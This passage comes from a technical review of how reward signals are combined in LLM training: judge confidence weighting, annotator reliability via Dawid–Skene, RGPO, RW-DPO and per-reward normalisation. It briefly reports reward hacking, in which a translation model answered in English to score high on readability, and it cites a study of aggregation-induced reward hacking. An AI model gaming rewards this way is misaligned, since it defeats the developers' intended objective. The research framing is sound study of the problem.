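Their method, RaRE, uses two judges. Each one reads the whole list of rules and rates a response from 1 to 5, so RaRE can show which judges and responses to trust but not which rules. It measures a judge's confidence without repeated calls, by reading the probability that the judge gave to each of the five ratings. The judge's weight is

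c = 1 / (1 + variance of those probabilities).

Suppose one judge gives a rating of 4 with certainty, while another gives 1 and 5 equal probability. The first has a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. The second has an average rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. A variance of 4 is the largest possible on this scale, so even the least confident judge gets a fifth of the weight of a fully confident one.

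RaRE also drops responses on which the judges disagree. If the judges' ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the response gets the average reward of the other responses in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

| Judges | Plain average | Confidence weights only | Dropping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.307 | – | 0.347 | – |
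| DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.330 | 0.295 | 0.364 |

The plain average fell between the scores of its two judges, 0.296 and 0.338, so averaging in a second judge gave a worse result than using DeepSeek alone. Gemini doesn't reveal its probabilities, so the first pair couldn't use confidence weights. With the second pair, dropping alone and confidence weights alone each did worse than either judge, but using both beat the best single judge by 0.025. Liu and colleagues call dropping the most effective part of RaRE, but in the second pair, removing the confidence weights lowered the score twice as much as removing dropping.

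GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader for these scores. When the team regraded the responses with a model from another family, RaRE still came first, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single judge. On a test of graduate-level science questions, its lead of 0.412 to 0.406 was not statistically significant.

The HealthBench result may also be partly due to chance. The team tried several thresholds for dropping responses with the first pair, which used whole-number ratings from 1 to 10. Under the printed formula, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 should drop the same responses, those whose ratings are at least three points apart. Yet the policies trained with these thresholds scored 0.301 and 0.330 on the same 1,000 prompts. If the code matches the formula, two training runs with the same settings differed by more than RaRE's lead over the best single judge. The published confidence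 intervals don't cover variation between training runs, because they come from resampling the test prompts.

The disagreements were mostly systematic. In later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE dropped about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those dropped. One question asked whether doctors could override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rules required a clear statement that they should not, but the response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

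GPT-4o-mini's average rating of 4.99 is possible only if nearly all of the probability is on 5, so its weight must have been at least 0.96, even though the rating was wrong. Weighting by confidence alone would have given the response a score of at least 3.4. Dropping the response avoids rewarding the violation, but also discards DeepSeek's correct objection.

RaRE compares raw ratings, so it would drop every response if one judge rated them all 1.5 points higher than the other, even if both judges ranked them identically. This constant difference does not harm GRPO training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A better remedy for a lenient judge would be to subtract each judge's own group average before comparing the ratings, which would leave only the cases where the judges disagree about which responses are better.

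For safety rules, a second judge may be most valuable when it disagrees with the first. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping disagreements could discard cases where only one judge notices a real safety problem. A developer could instead send those responses to a stronger judge or a human annotator. However, a second judge can't reveal errors that both judges share. The policy got worse on HealthBench's medical emergencies with every judge and pair of judges in the team's breakdown, including RaRE's best combination.

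## How is an annotator's reliability estimated and used?

When several people label the same preference pairs, a developer can estimate how often each of them is right, even without knowing the correct labels. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which estimated the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The same calculation works for preference labels, and researchers have used it to train language models.

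### The Dawid–Skene model

The model assumes that every pair has an unobserved true label, such as "A is better". Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that the annotator reports k when the true label is t. An annotator who says "tie" to avoid choosing has large entries in the tie column. If the only labels are A and B, and the annotator is equally accurate on both, a single number p, the annotator's reliability, describes the whole table.

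A computer fits the model by alternating two steps, usually starting from the majority vote:

1. For each pair, calculate the probability of each possible true label t. It is proportional to π_t · Π_j C_j(t, y_j), where π_t is how common t is overall and y_j is annotator j's label.
2. Recalculate the confusion matrices by counting. C_j(t, k) becomes the share of k among annotator j's labels on pairs whose true label is t, with each pair counted in proportion to its probability from step 1. π_t becomes the average probability of t.

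Suppose annotator 1 is right 90% of the time and annotators 2 and 3 are right 60% of the time, and A and B are equally likely to be better. Annotator 1 picks A and the other two pick B. Then

P(A is better) = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8.

So annotator 1 outvotes the other two.

The model can estimate these reliabilities from how often annotators agree. Two annotators with reliabilities p_a and p_b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their agreement rate is ½ + 2(p_a − ½)(p_b − ½). Here annotator 1 agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. These three rates are enough to solve for three reliabilities, whereas two annotators would give only one rate for two unknowns. Reliabilities of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same rates, so the developer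 also has to assume that annotators are generally better than chance.

Estimating reliability from agreement rates takes a lot of data when annotators are weak. With 1,000 shared pairs, the margin of error on each agreement rate is about three points, while annotators 2 and 3 agree with each other only two points more often than chance. The fitting can also be slow, and Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". Majority vote gives initial reliability estimates of 82%, 76% and 76% for the three annotators. Even with unlimited data, it takes about five more rounds before annotator 1's label outweighs the other two, and hundreds before the estimates settle near 90%, 60% and 60%.

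### Weighting votes by log-odds

A weighted vote gives the same answer as the calculation above if each annotator's weight is

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Annotator 1 gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each. A wins by 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 0.8 again. An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Six annotators with 60% reliability would be needed to outvote one with 90%.

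*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) showed that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors if the errors are independent, both answers are equally likely in advance, and the reliabilities are known.

In practice the reliabilities are estimates. If an annotator gets 90 out of 100 checked answers right, the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, and the weight from 1.6 to 2.8. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) also analyses a more cautious weight for small samples, p − ½, which is usable even after a single checked answer. However, it undervalues very good annotators. For example, five annotators with 60% reliability are enough to outvote one with 90%.

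### When annotators share a bias

The assumption that annotators make errors independently is the one most likely to cause trouble. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 both always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is better 60% of the time. Each is as reliable as before, but they now agree with each other 100% of the time, and annotator 1 agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model fits these rates perfectly by giving annotators 2 and 3 a reliability of 100% and annotator 1 a reliability of 58%. Whenever annotator 1 disagrees with the other two, the model assigns a probability of 100% to annotator 1 being wrong, although annotator 1 is right in 86% of those cases.

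Adding more annotators with the same bias doesn't help. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method which assumes raters are independent can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many raters vote, even if each one is better than chance. The paper is about language-model judges, but the result applies equally to people. Looking for pairs with uncertain labels won't reveal the shared bias, because a wrong label can have a high estimated probability (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026). A few hundred pairs with trusted answers would reveal it, since annotators 2 and 3 would get only 60% right.

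The model also assumes that each pair has one true label. Nitzan and Paroush's rule was meant for people with "identical objectives" who differ in ability. If annotators want different things from a response, the model counts the minority's preferences as mistakes.

### RGPO

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used Dawid–Skene to prepare data for direct preference optimization (DPO). They tested this method, which they call reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), on two datasets, using only the helpfulness judgments. The first, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowdworkers. The second is a version of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 that keeps the disagreements between annotators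 and has 11,824 pairs.

RGPO first infers whether A is better, B is better or the two are tied, and drops the pairs it infers to be ties. An annotator's reliability is their average accuracy over the three possible true labels. RGPO then weights each remaining pair by how far the annotators agree:

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (1 + tanh(s / λ)), with λ = 1 by default.

P is A's share of the votes, where each vote counts in proportion to the annotator's reliability and ties don't count. If everyone agrees, s is 1 and the pair's weight is 0.88. If the votes are evenly split, s is 0 and the weight is 0.5, which is 57% of a unanimous pair's weight. With equally reliable annotators, a three-to-one vote gives 67% of the unanimous weight.

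RGPO gives a lot of weight to pairs on which the annotators can't agree. For example, on a MultiPref prompt about good ways to keep food warm, two annotators preferred response A and two preferred B. RGPO labelled A the winner, and unless the annotators' reliabilities were very unequal, the pair would have kept nearly 60% of the weight of a unanimous pair. Huang and colleagues, however, describe the weights on such pairs as "minimal".

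The formula for P also discards much of the information in the Dawid–Skene estimates, because it uses reliability rather than its log-odds. In the worked example, A gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 43% of the vote, even though the probability that A is better is 80%. RGPO would choose A as the winner but weight the pair as if the vote were almost evenly split. A weight based on the 80% would avoid this contradiction.

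### Did RGPO produce better models?

The team trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two related algorithms, SimPO and IPO. They compared the models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two automatically graded benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 gives both a raw win rate and one corrected for the grader's bias toward long answers. Across both datasets, there were 36 comparisons between training with RGPO and training without it. RGPO scored higher in 32 of them, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. The four declines were all with Qwen, and none exceeded 1.1 points.

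RGPO's biggest gains came with SimPO, but some of them only recovered part of what ordinary SimPO had lost. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO lowered Llama's raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO it was 25.6%, still below Llama's win rate before training on the data.

The table shows tests of the separate parts, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
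|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| Inferred labels without weights | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Weights without inferred labels | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels, weighted by s without scaling | 39.1 | 35.5 | – |
| DPO without low-confidence labels | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels, and the weights add about a point. Using s directly as the weight, which gives an evenly split pair no weight, did no better than plain DPO and worse than using the inferred labels without weights.

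Even the one-point gain from the weights may be noise. The team tried six values of λ, with larger values making the weights more equal. Raising λ from 2.5 to 3 increased an evenly split pair's weight only from 72% to 76% of a unanimous pair's, but the length-corrected win rate rose from 36.4% to 39.1%, the highest of the six. A 2.7-point difference after such a small change suggests that chance could produce a gap as large as RGPO's whole lead over DPO on that measure. The paper lists only one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

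The inferred labels may help mainly because RGPO drops more pairs as ties. With an equal vote, 12% of pairs are ties on both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, while RGPO infers ties for 29% and 32% respectively. On MultiPref, RGPO therefore trains on 19% fewer pairs, which explains why each pass through the data takes 19% less time. The extra ties may be pairs with no clear winner, as Huang and colleagues argue, but dropping the same number of pairs with the closest votes might work just as well and would need no reliability estimates. Their nearest comparison, in the last row of the table, removed only the 4% of labels that annotators had marked as unsure or guesses.

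### Who were the annotators?

MultiPref identifies its annotators, so RGPO can track each person's labels across pairs. The average reliability was 0.65, and most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. Some were below 0.4, mostly because those people had labelled very few pairs. It would be safer to pull scores based on little data towards the average, so that a new annotator isn't mistaken for a careless one.

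An annotator's estimated reliability also depends on which pairs they happen to get. Huang and colleagues say their scores allow for difficulty, but the Dawid–Skene model has no term for it, so someone who gets unusually hard pairs will tend to look less reliable.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify who gave each rating, so RGPO uses the rating's position in the list, as if the same person had given the first rating for every pair. The estimated reliability of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and the positions also differed in the average and spread of their scores. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the positions capture real differences in rating behaviour. They may, but later positions could also look worse because they are filled only for pairs that needed extra ratings. Shuffling the ratings within each pair and rerunning RGPO would show whether the positions matter. If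 the gains stayed the same, they couldn't be due to knowing which annotators were reliable.

### A weight for each comparison

Many datasets have only one label per pair, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO) instead compares each label with the policy's own prediction. It starts with ordinary DPO and gives every label a weight of 1. The weight stays at 1 unless the policy's prediction strongly contradicts the label, in which case it falls. At some settings it can fall to 0, which reverses the label. The method then trains the policy further with the new weights and repeats the process.

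A single label gives only limited evidence of an annotator's reliability. Suppose A's true reward is higher than B's by d, and the label is equally likely to be sound or reversed. Even someone who knew d would misjudge which it was with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d)), which is 27% for d = 1 and 5% for d = 3. When the two rewards are nearly equal, a reversed label is almost impossible to distinguish from a sound one.

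In simulations where the correct rewards were known, RW-DPO reduced the average error in the estimated rewards from 0.63 to 0.38 when labels were reversed at random. Most of this improvement was in the size of the rewards. Their direction, which determines how responses rank, was almost as far off as with DPO. RW-DPO did better when only clear-cut labels were reversed. It flagged 95% of the reversed labels and less than 1% of the sound ones, and it also improved the direction of the rewards.

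In a harder test, the researchers reversed up to 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons and trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how often a reward model preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO is another method that corrects individual labels. The last two columns show how much of each method's total correction fell on labels that had been reversed.

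| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO | PLC-DPO correction on reversed labels | RW-DPO correction on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% | 30% | 51% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO kept their win rates steady while DPO's fell, and both also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. RW-DPO found about 30% of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged 11 to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO, even though its corrections hit reversed labels no more often than random corrections would. Finding the bad labels therefore can't be the whole reason for the gains. Errors in the original labels may explain part of them, and training the policy less strongly towards labels that conflict with its own ranking may explain the rest.

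A shared bias also distorts RW-DPO. If many annotators favour long answers, the first round of DPO trains the policy to favour long answers. The policy's preferences then match the biased labels, which keep their full weight, and often conflict with labels from annotators who correctly chose a short answer. The paper acknowledges that when errors follow such a pattern, the method can stay close to its misleading starting point.

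A developer can estimate an annotator's reliability without relying on the policy or other annotators by asking the annotator the same question again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, then weighting their labels by that score. This would catch careless annotators but not consistent mistakes, such as always picking the longer answer.

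### A separate estimate for each annotator and rule

Annotators may apply some rules more reliably than others, so a developer training one reward head per rule would ideally have a reliability score for each annotator on each rule.

Estimating each annotator's reliability on each rule requires persistent annotator identities, separate labels for each rule, and at least three people rating many of the same responses. It also requires a fair amount of data. With 200 ratings checked against known labels, an estimated reliability of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and the margin is wider if the true labels have to be inferred. Collecting 200 ratings per annotator per rule would take 200,000 ratings for 100 annotators and ten rules. That could be about 6,700 responses, each rated by three of the annotators under all ten rules. HelpSteer2 has more responses than that, rated on five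 attributes, but it doesn't identify the annotators.

An annotator's reliability is harder to estimate on rules that responses rarely break. If one response in a hundred reveals private data, 200 ratings include about two violations, too few to tell whether the annotator notices them. Collecting 50 violations would take about 5,000 ratings per annotator. A developer could instead choose responses likely to break the rule, or ask raters to provoke violations, as DeepMind did with Sparrow.

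No published study appears to have estimated each human annotator's reliability under each rule and used the results to train a reward model. The closest work concerns language-model judges. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates, without human labels, how well each judge distinguishes better from worse items on each quality, such as coherence or relevance. On a five-point scale, the method estimates five numbers per judge and quality, compared with 20 for Dawid–Skene, which ignores the fact that the ratings are ordered. It also uses the correlations between qualities, so ratings of coherence help to estimate relevance. On 1,600 summaries, its scores had an average correlation of 0.568 with human ratings, against 0.561 for Dawid–Skene and 0.543 for a plain average. Ahn used the method to evaluate text and did not train a model on the results.

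Studies of human raters have measured something close to reliability, but not reliability itself. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) analysed hate-speech ratings from 11,143 people on ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. Its model gives each person a single severity score for how reluctant they are to call a comment hateful, and only the language models get a separate adjustment for each question. Severity differs from reliability because a strict rater can still be accurate.

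Researchers could use existing MultiPref data for a first test of whether the same annotators are reliable across different kinds of judgment. MultiPref's annotators judged which response was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless, and they supplied about 184 labels each on average. The test would fit Dawid–Skene separately to each kind of judgment and compare the resulting reliability scores. If the same people are reliable each time, one score per annotator is probably enough for rules like these. If not, the helpfulness scores that RGPO calculated would be a poor guide to whose safety labels to trust.

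## Why do equal weights not give rules equal influence?

Two rules with the same weight can affect the combined reward very differently, depending on how widely their scores vary and how those scores correlate with the scores for other rules. A developer who wants to give reliable rules more influence first needs to know how much influence each rule already has.

### Spread and effective weight

Suppose a privacy head and a health head each have a weight of 0.5, and their scores are uncorrelated. The standard deviation is 0.05 for privacy scores and 0.25 for health scores. A response that is one standard deviation above average on privacy gains 0.025 in the combined reward. One that is one standard deviation above average on health gains 0.125, five times as much. The health head therefore accounts for 96% of the variance in the combined reward. To have equal influence, the heads would need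 weights of 0.83 for privacy and 0.17 for health.

Correlation matters too. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that when GRPO adds up several rewards, the correlation between reward k and the advantage is, for large groups,

(σ_k² + Σ_{j≠k} Cov(r_k, r_j)) / (σ_k σ)

where σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k, σ is that of the total, and each reward already includes its nominal weight. In the example, this gives 0.20 for privacy and 0.98 for health. If the two heads had a correlation below −0.2, the figure for privacy would be negative. Training would then tend to make responses worse on privacy, even though privacy has a positive weight.

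Something similar happened when the team trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, which varied more. GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. When the team divided each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, the model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A judge not used in training preferred that model's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the GRPO model's.

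### What this means for entropy weights

A rule whose scores bunch together often has both low entropy and a small standard deviation. ENCORE gives such a rule a high nominal weight, which partly offsets its otherwise small influence. But entropy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. The table shows three invented rules at ENCORE's default temperature, with influence measured relative to the first rule.

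| Scores, all equally common | Standard deviation | Entropy | ENCORE weight | Influence with equal weights | Influence with ENCORE weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | 0.26 | 2.20 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 10 | 10 |

ENCORE halves the second rule's advantage over the first but doesn't change the third rule's advantage. Li and colleagues apply their weights to raw scores between 0 and 1, so the rules in their equal-weight baseline probably didn't have equal influence. Some of ENCORE's lead over that baseline could come from correcting differences in spread, not from favouring reliable rules. A fairer baseline would divide each head's scores by their standard deviation before weighting them equally.

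### Reward gain imbalance

Standard deviation mixes two things, real differences between responses and noise. Fan, Wu and colleagues separate them in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. Their judge answers yes or no to whether a response meets a criterion, and the score D_k is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They write it as

D_k = a_k + Δ_k Y_k + ε_k

where Y_k is 1 if the response really meets criterion k and 0 if not, a_k is the average score of responses that fail, and ε_k is the remaining error. Δ_k is the reward gain, the difference between the average scores of responses that pass and those that fail. With K criteria and equal weights, meeting criterion k adds Δ_k/K to the expected reward, not 1/K. For the judge Mistral-7B on PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every criterion, the gains had an average of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9.

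The difference between the rewards of responses i and j then has three parts, R_i − R_j = B + G + E:

- B = Δ̄(S_i − S_j)/K, where S is the number of criteria a response meets and Δ̄ is the average gain. This is the difference there would be if all gains were equal.
- G = (1/K) Σ (Δ_k − Δ̄)(Y_ik − Y_jk), the effect of unequal gains.
- E = (1/K) Σ (ε_ik − ε_jk), the effect of errors.

Suppose the gain is 20 for privacy and 5 each for toxicity and health advice. Response i names Sam but is polite and correct, while j protects Sam but is insulting and wrong. Response i meets two criteria and j meets one, so B is 3.3. But G is −6.7, so without any judging errors, j still wins by 3.3. (The paper counts i as the better response because it meets more criteria. A developer who cares most about privacy might be happy with the result.)

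Fan and colleagues used the true labels to subtract a_k from each score and divide by Δ_k, so that every criterion had a gain of 1. This correction made the rankings worse. Their main measure, Exact, is the percentage of prompts for which the reward puts all the responses in the right order. On PointRubric with Mistral-7B, Exact fell from 75.3 to 70.3.

Equalising criteria by dividing each score by its gain can do harm because it also rescales the errors. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 2, and both have errors with a standard deviation of 4, the division changes those standard deviations to 0.2 and 2. The criterion that the judge can barely assess then contributes ten times as much noise as the other. The team also estimated the gains separately for each prompt, and one of the two datasets has only six responses per prompt. An estimate from so few responses can easily be close to zero,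 and dividing by it produces very large scores. A developer with ten fixed safety rules could estimate each gain from thousands of responses, so equalising might do less harm there.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one score can count. Their method, Dual-Center Clipping, sorts all the scores for a prompt, across responses and criteria, and splits them into a low and a high cluster. The split minimises the total distance between the scores and the median of their cluster. The method then raises scores below the low cluster's median to that median, and lowers scores above the high cluster's median to that median.

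For example, suppose response i scores −5, 4 and 6 on three criteria, and response j scores 20, −8 and −6. Response i passes two criteria and j passes only one, but j has the higher total, 6 against 5. The negative cluster (−8, −6, −5) has a median of −6, and the positive cluster (4, 6, 20) has a median of 6. Clipping the scores to these medians changes j's to 6, −6 and −6 and leaves i's unchanged, so i then has the higher total, 5 against −6.

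The table shows the Exact scores with equal weights. The RubricHub-6 dataset has six responses per prompt, and its labels come from a model.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equal gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 70.3 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 79.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 42.1 |

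Clipping helped in all four cases, but only the last gain was large. Using the better judge helped much more. On a separate part of PointRubric, clipping raised Mistral's score from 75.8 to 80.2 but lowered Qwen's from 81.6 to 81.0.

The results for trained policies are stronger. The team trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with GRPO, using three random seeds per method. Training with raw scores raised the model's average score on WritingBench from 43.3 to 45.8, while training with clipped scores raised it to 52.2. Nobody has reported a similar test with safety rules, where clipping could do harm. If a response gives clear instructions for making a poison, its very low score on that rule may be correct, and clipping would score it like a less serious failure.

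### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the NVIDIA method, deals with unequal spreads by rescaling each reward within its group of responses before adding:

A = Σ w_k (r_k − mean_k) / sd_k

It then rescales A across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The earlier MO-GRPO method is the same except that it omits this last step.

In the measles group of four answers, A scores 0.7 lower than B on privacy and 0.6 higher on health advice, so B has a slightly higher total with equal weights. But the standard deviation is 0.40 for the privacy scores and 0.35 for the health scores, so both gaps are 1.73 standard deviations and the two answers tie under GDPO.

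Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with ordinary GRPO on three kinds of task. The first was tool calling, where a model must call the right software function in the right format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, while correct formatting was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. When they instead removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

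For mathematics, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in ten. The largest accuracy gain was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the smallest model got 29.4% right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mainly avoided the accuracy loss that GRPO caused while shortening answers. In coding tests with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of test cases passed by one to three percentage points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about the same, but GDPO produced fewer bugs.

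Even after normalisation, the nominal weights didn't reliably control the result. Keeping answers short is much easier than solving hard problems, and the models learned it first. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that fixed weights steer training towards the easiest rewards. Its method raises the weight of rewards that lag behind, have stopped improving or fluctuate a lot. Raising the weight of fluctuating rewards is almost the reverse of reliability weighting, since a reward may fluctuate because the judge is noisy.

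GDPO can also amplify noise. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect weights each reward by w_k/σ_k on each prompt, so the less a reward varies across the prompt's answers, the more each difference counts. In their tool-calling experiments, answers that scored above zero on accuracy had length rewards that ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76. If all the answers to a prompt scored above zero, GDPO scaled these trivial differences up to the same size as larger ones. On new prompts, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO with three rewards (0.446 against 0.397), but GRPO was slightly ahead with two and with four.

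For a yes/no safety rule, this scaling penalises each failure more when failures are rare. If 8 of 16 responses break the rule, each of those 8 scores −0.97 on it after normalising, but if only one does, it scores −3.75. The larger penalty is useful if the violation is real, but if the judge made a mistake, GDPO severely punishes a good response.

Rescaling trained reward heads can also give a very noisy rule too much influence. A head trained on squared error learns to predict the average rating that a response would get. If the judge's ratings are mostly random, the head can't predict them, so its output hardly varies and the rule has little influence on the raw sum. Rescaling would restore that influence. A developer can check for this by comparing the spread of the head's output with the spread of the ratings it learned from. If the ratings vary widely but the output doesn't, the ratings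 may be mostly noise, or the head may have learned the rule badly, and the rule shouldn't be scaled up.

Normalising over a large dataset instead of within each group would at least avoid exaggerating tiny differences on individual prompts. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, using running averages.

### The best linear weights

With labelled preference pairs, a developer can work out which weights would pick the better response most often. For each pair, subtract the worse response's head scores from the better one's. Let δ be the list of average differences, and let Σ be the matrix of their variances and covariances. With weights w, the combined margin has mean wᵀδ and variance wᵀΣw. If the margins are roughly normally distributed, the reward ranks a pair correctly with probability

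Φ(wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best weights maximise the ratio in brackets. Setting its derivative to zero gives

(wᵀΣw) δ = (wᵀδ) Σw.

The two terms in brackets are single numbers, so they affect only the scale of w. Σw must therefore be proportional to δ, which means that

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ.

If the heads are uncorrelated, this simplifies to w_k ∝ δ_k/σ_k². If they are also equally informative, meaning that δ_k/σ_k is the same for each, the best weights are inversely proportional to the standard deviations. Dividing each score by its standard deviation and using equal weights has the same effect.

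Correlation between heads changes the weights they should get. In an example with three heads, each has an average difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is uncorrelated with either. Solving for the weights gives 1/1.9, or about 0.53, for each of the first two and 1 for the third. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49.

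Each head picks the better response 84% of the time, so weighting by reliability alone would give all three the same weight. The first two heads, which largely repeat each other, would then get two thirds of the total weight, so the reward would count the same evidence twice. The Dawid–Skene model has a similar problem with annotators who share a bias.

Estimating δ requires labels, but some methods account for correlation without them. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a list of ones. This is equivalent to whitening the scores, which makes them uncorrelated with equal variance, and then adding them with equal weights. *MatrixReward* multiplies each rule's spread by the sum of 1 − ρ over the other rules, where ρ is the correlation between two rules. The table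 applies these formulas to the three heads.

| Method | Heads 1 and 2, each | Head 3 | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 91.5% |
| Whitening | 0.30 | 0.41 | 92.1% |
| *MatrixReward* formula | 0.26 | 0.48 | 92.4% |
| Best weights | 0.26 | 0.49 | 92.4% |

Counting the evidence twice lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point here, but the loss grows with the number of near-copies. If nine heads have pairwise correlations of 0.9 and a tenth is independent, equal weights rank 87.6% of pairs correctly and the best weights rank 92.6%. The best weights give the independent head 48% of the total, while equal weights give it 10%. A list of safety rules with nine versions of "avoid toxic language" and one privacy rule could have this problem.

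Whitening gave a modest benefit in Meta's experiments. GPT-4o judged responses against automatically written criteria, and the team combined the results in three ways. On 10,200 pairs with human preferences, the combined score identified the preferred response 71.2% of the time with equal weights, 72.6% with weights chosen by a language model, and 73.7% with whitening. Whitening also produced the best policies. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with whitening scored 82.8 on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, compared with 81.3 for equal weights.

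The choice of criteria mattered far more than the weights. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o got 55.6% right without criteria and 42.9% with criteria it had written without seeing sample responses. With Meta's refined criteria, it got 70.0% right with equal weights and 73.3% with whitening.

### Corrections that reverse a rule

Correcting for correlation can give a useful rule a negative weight. Suppose two heads have a correlation of 0.9, standard deviations of 1, and average differences of 1 and 0.85. The best weights are then in the ratio 0.235 to −0.05. The reward falls when the second score rises, even though the second head is nearly as informative as the first. If the second average difference were 0.95, its weight would be positive. An estimation error of 0.1 could therefore change whether training encourages or discourages following the rule.

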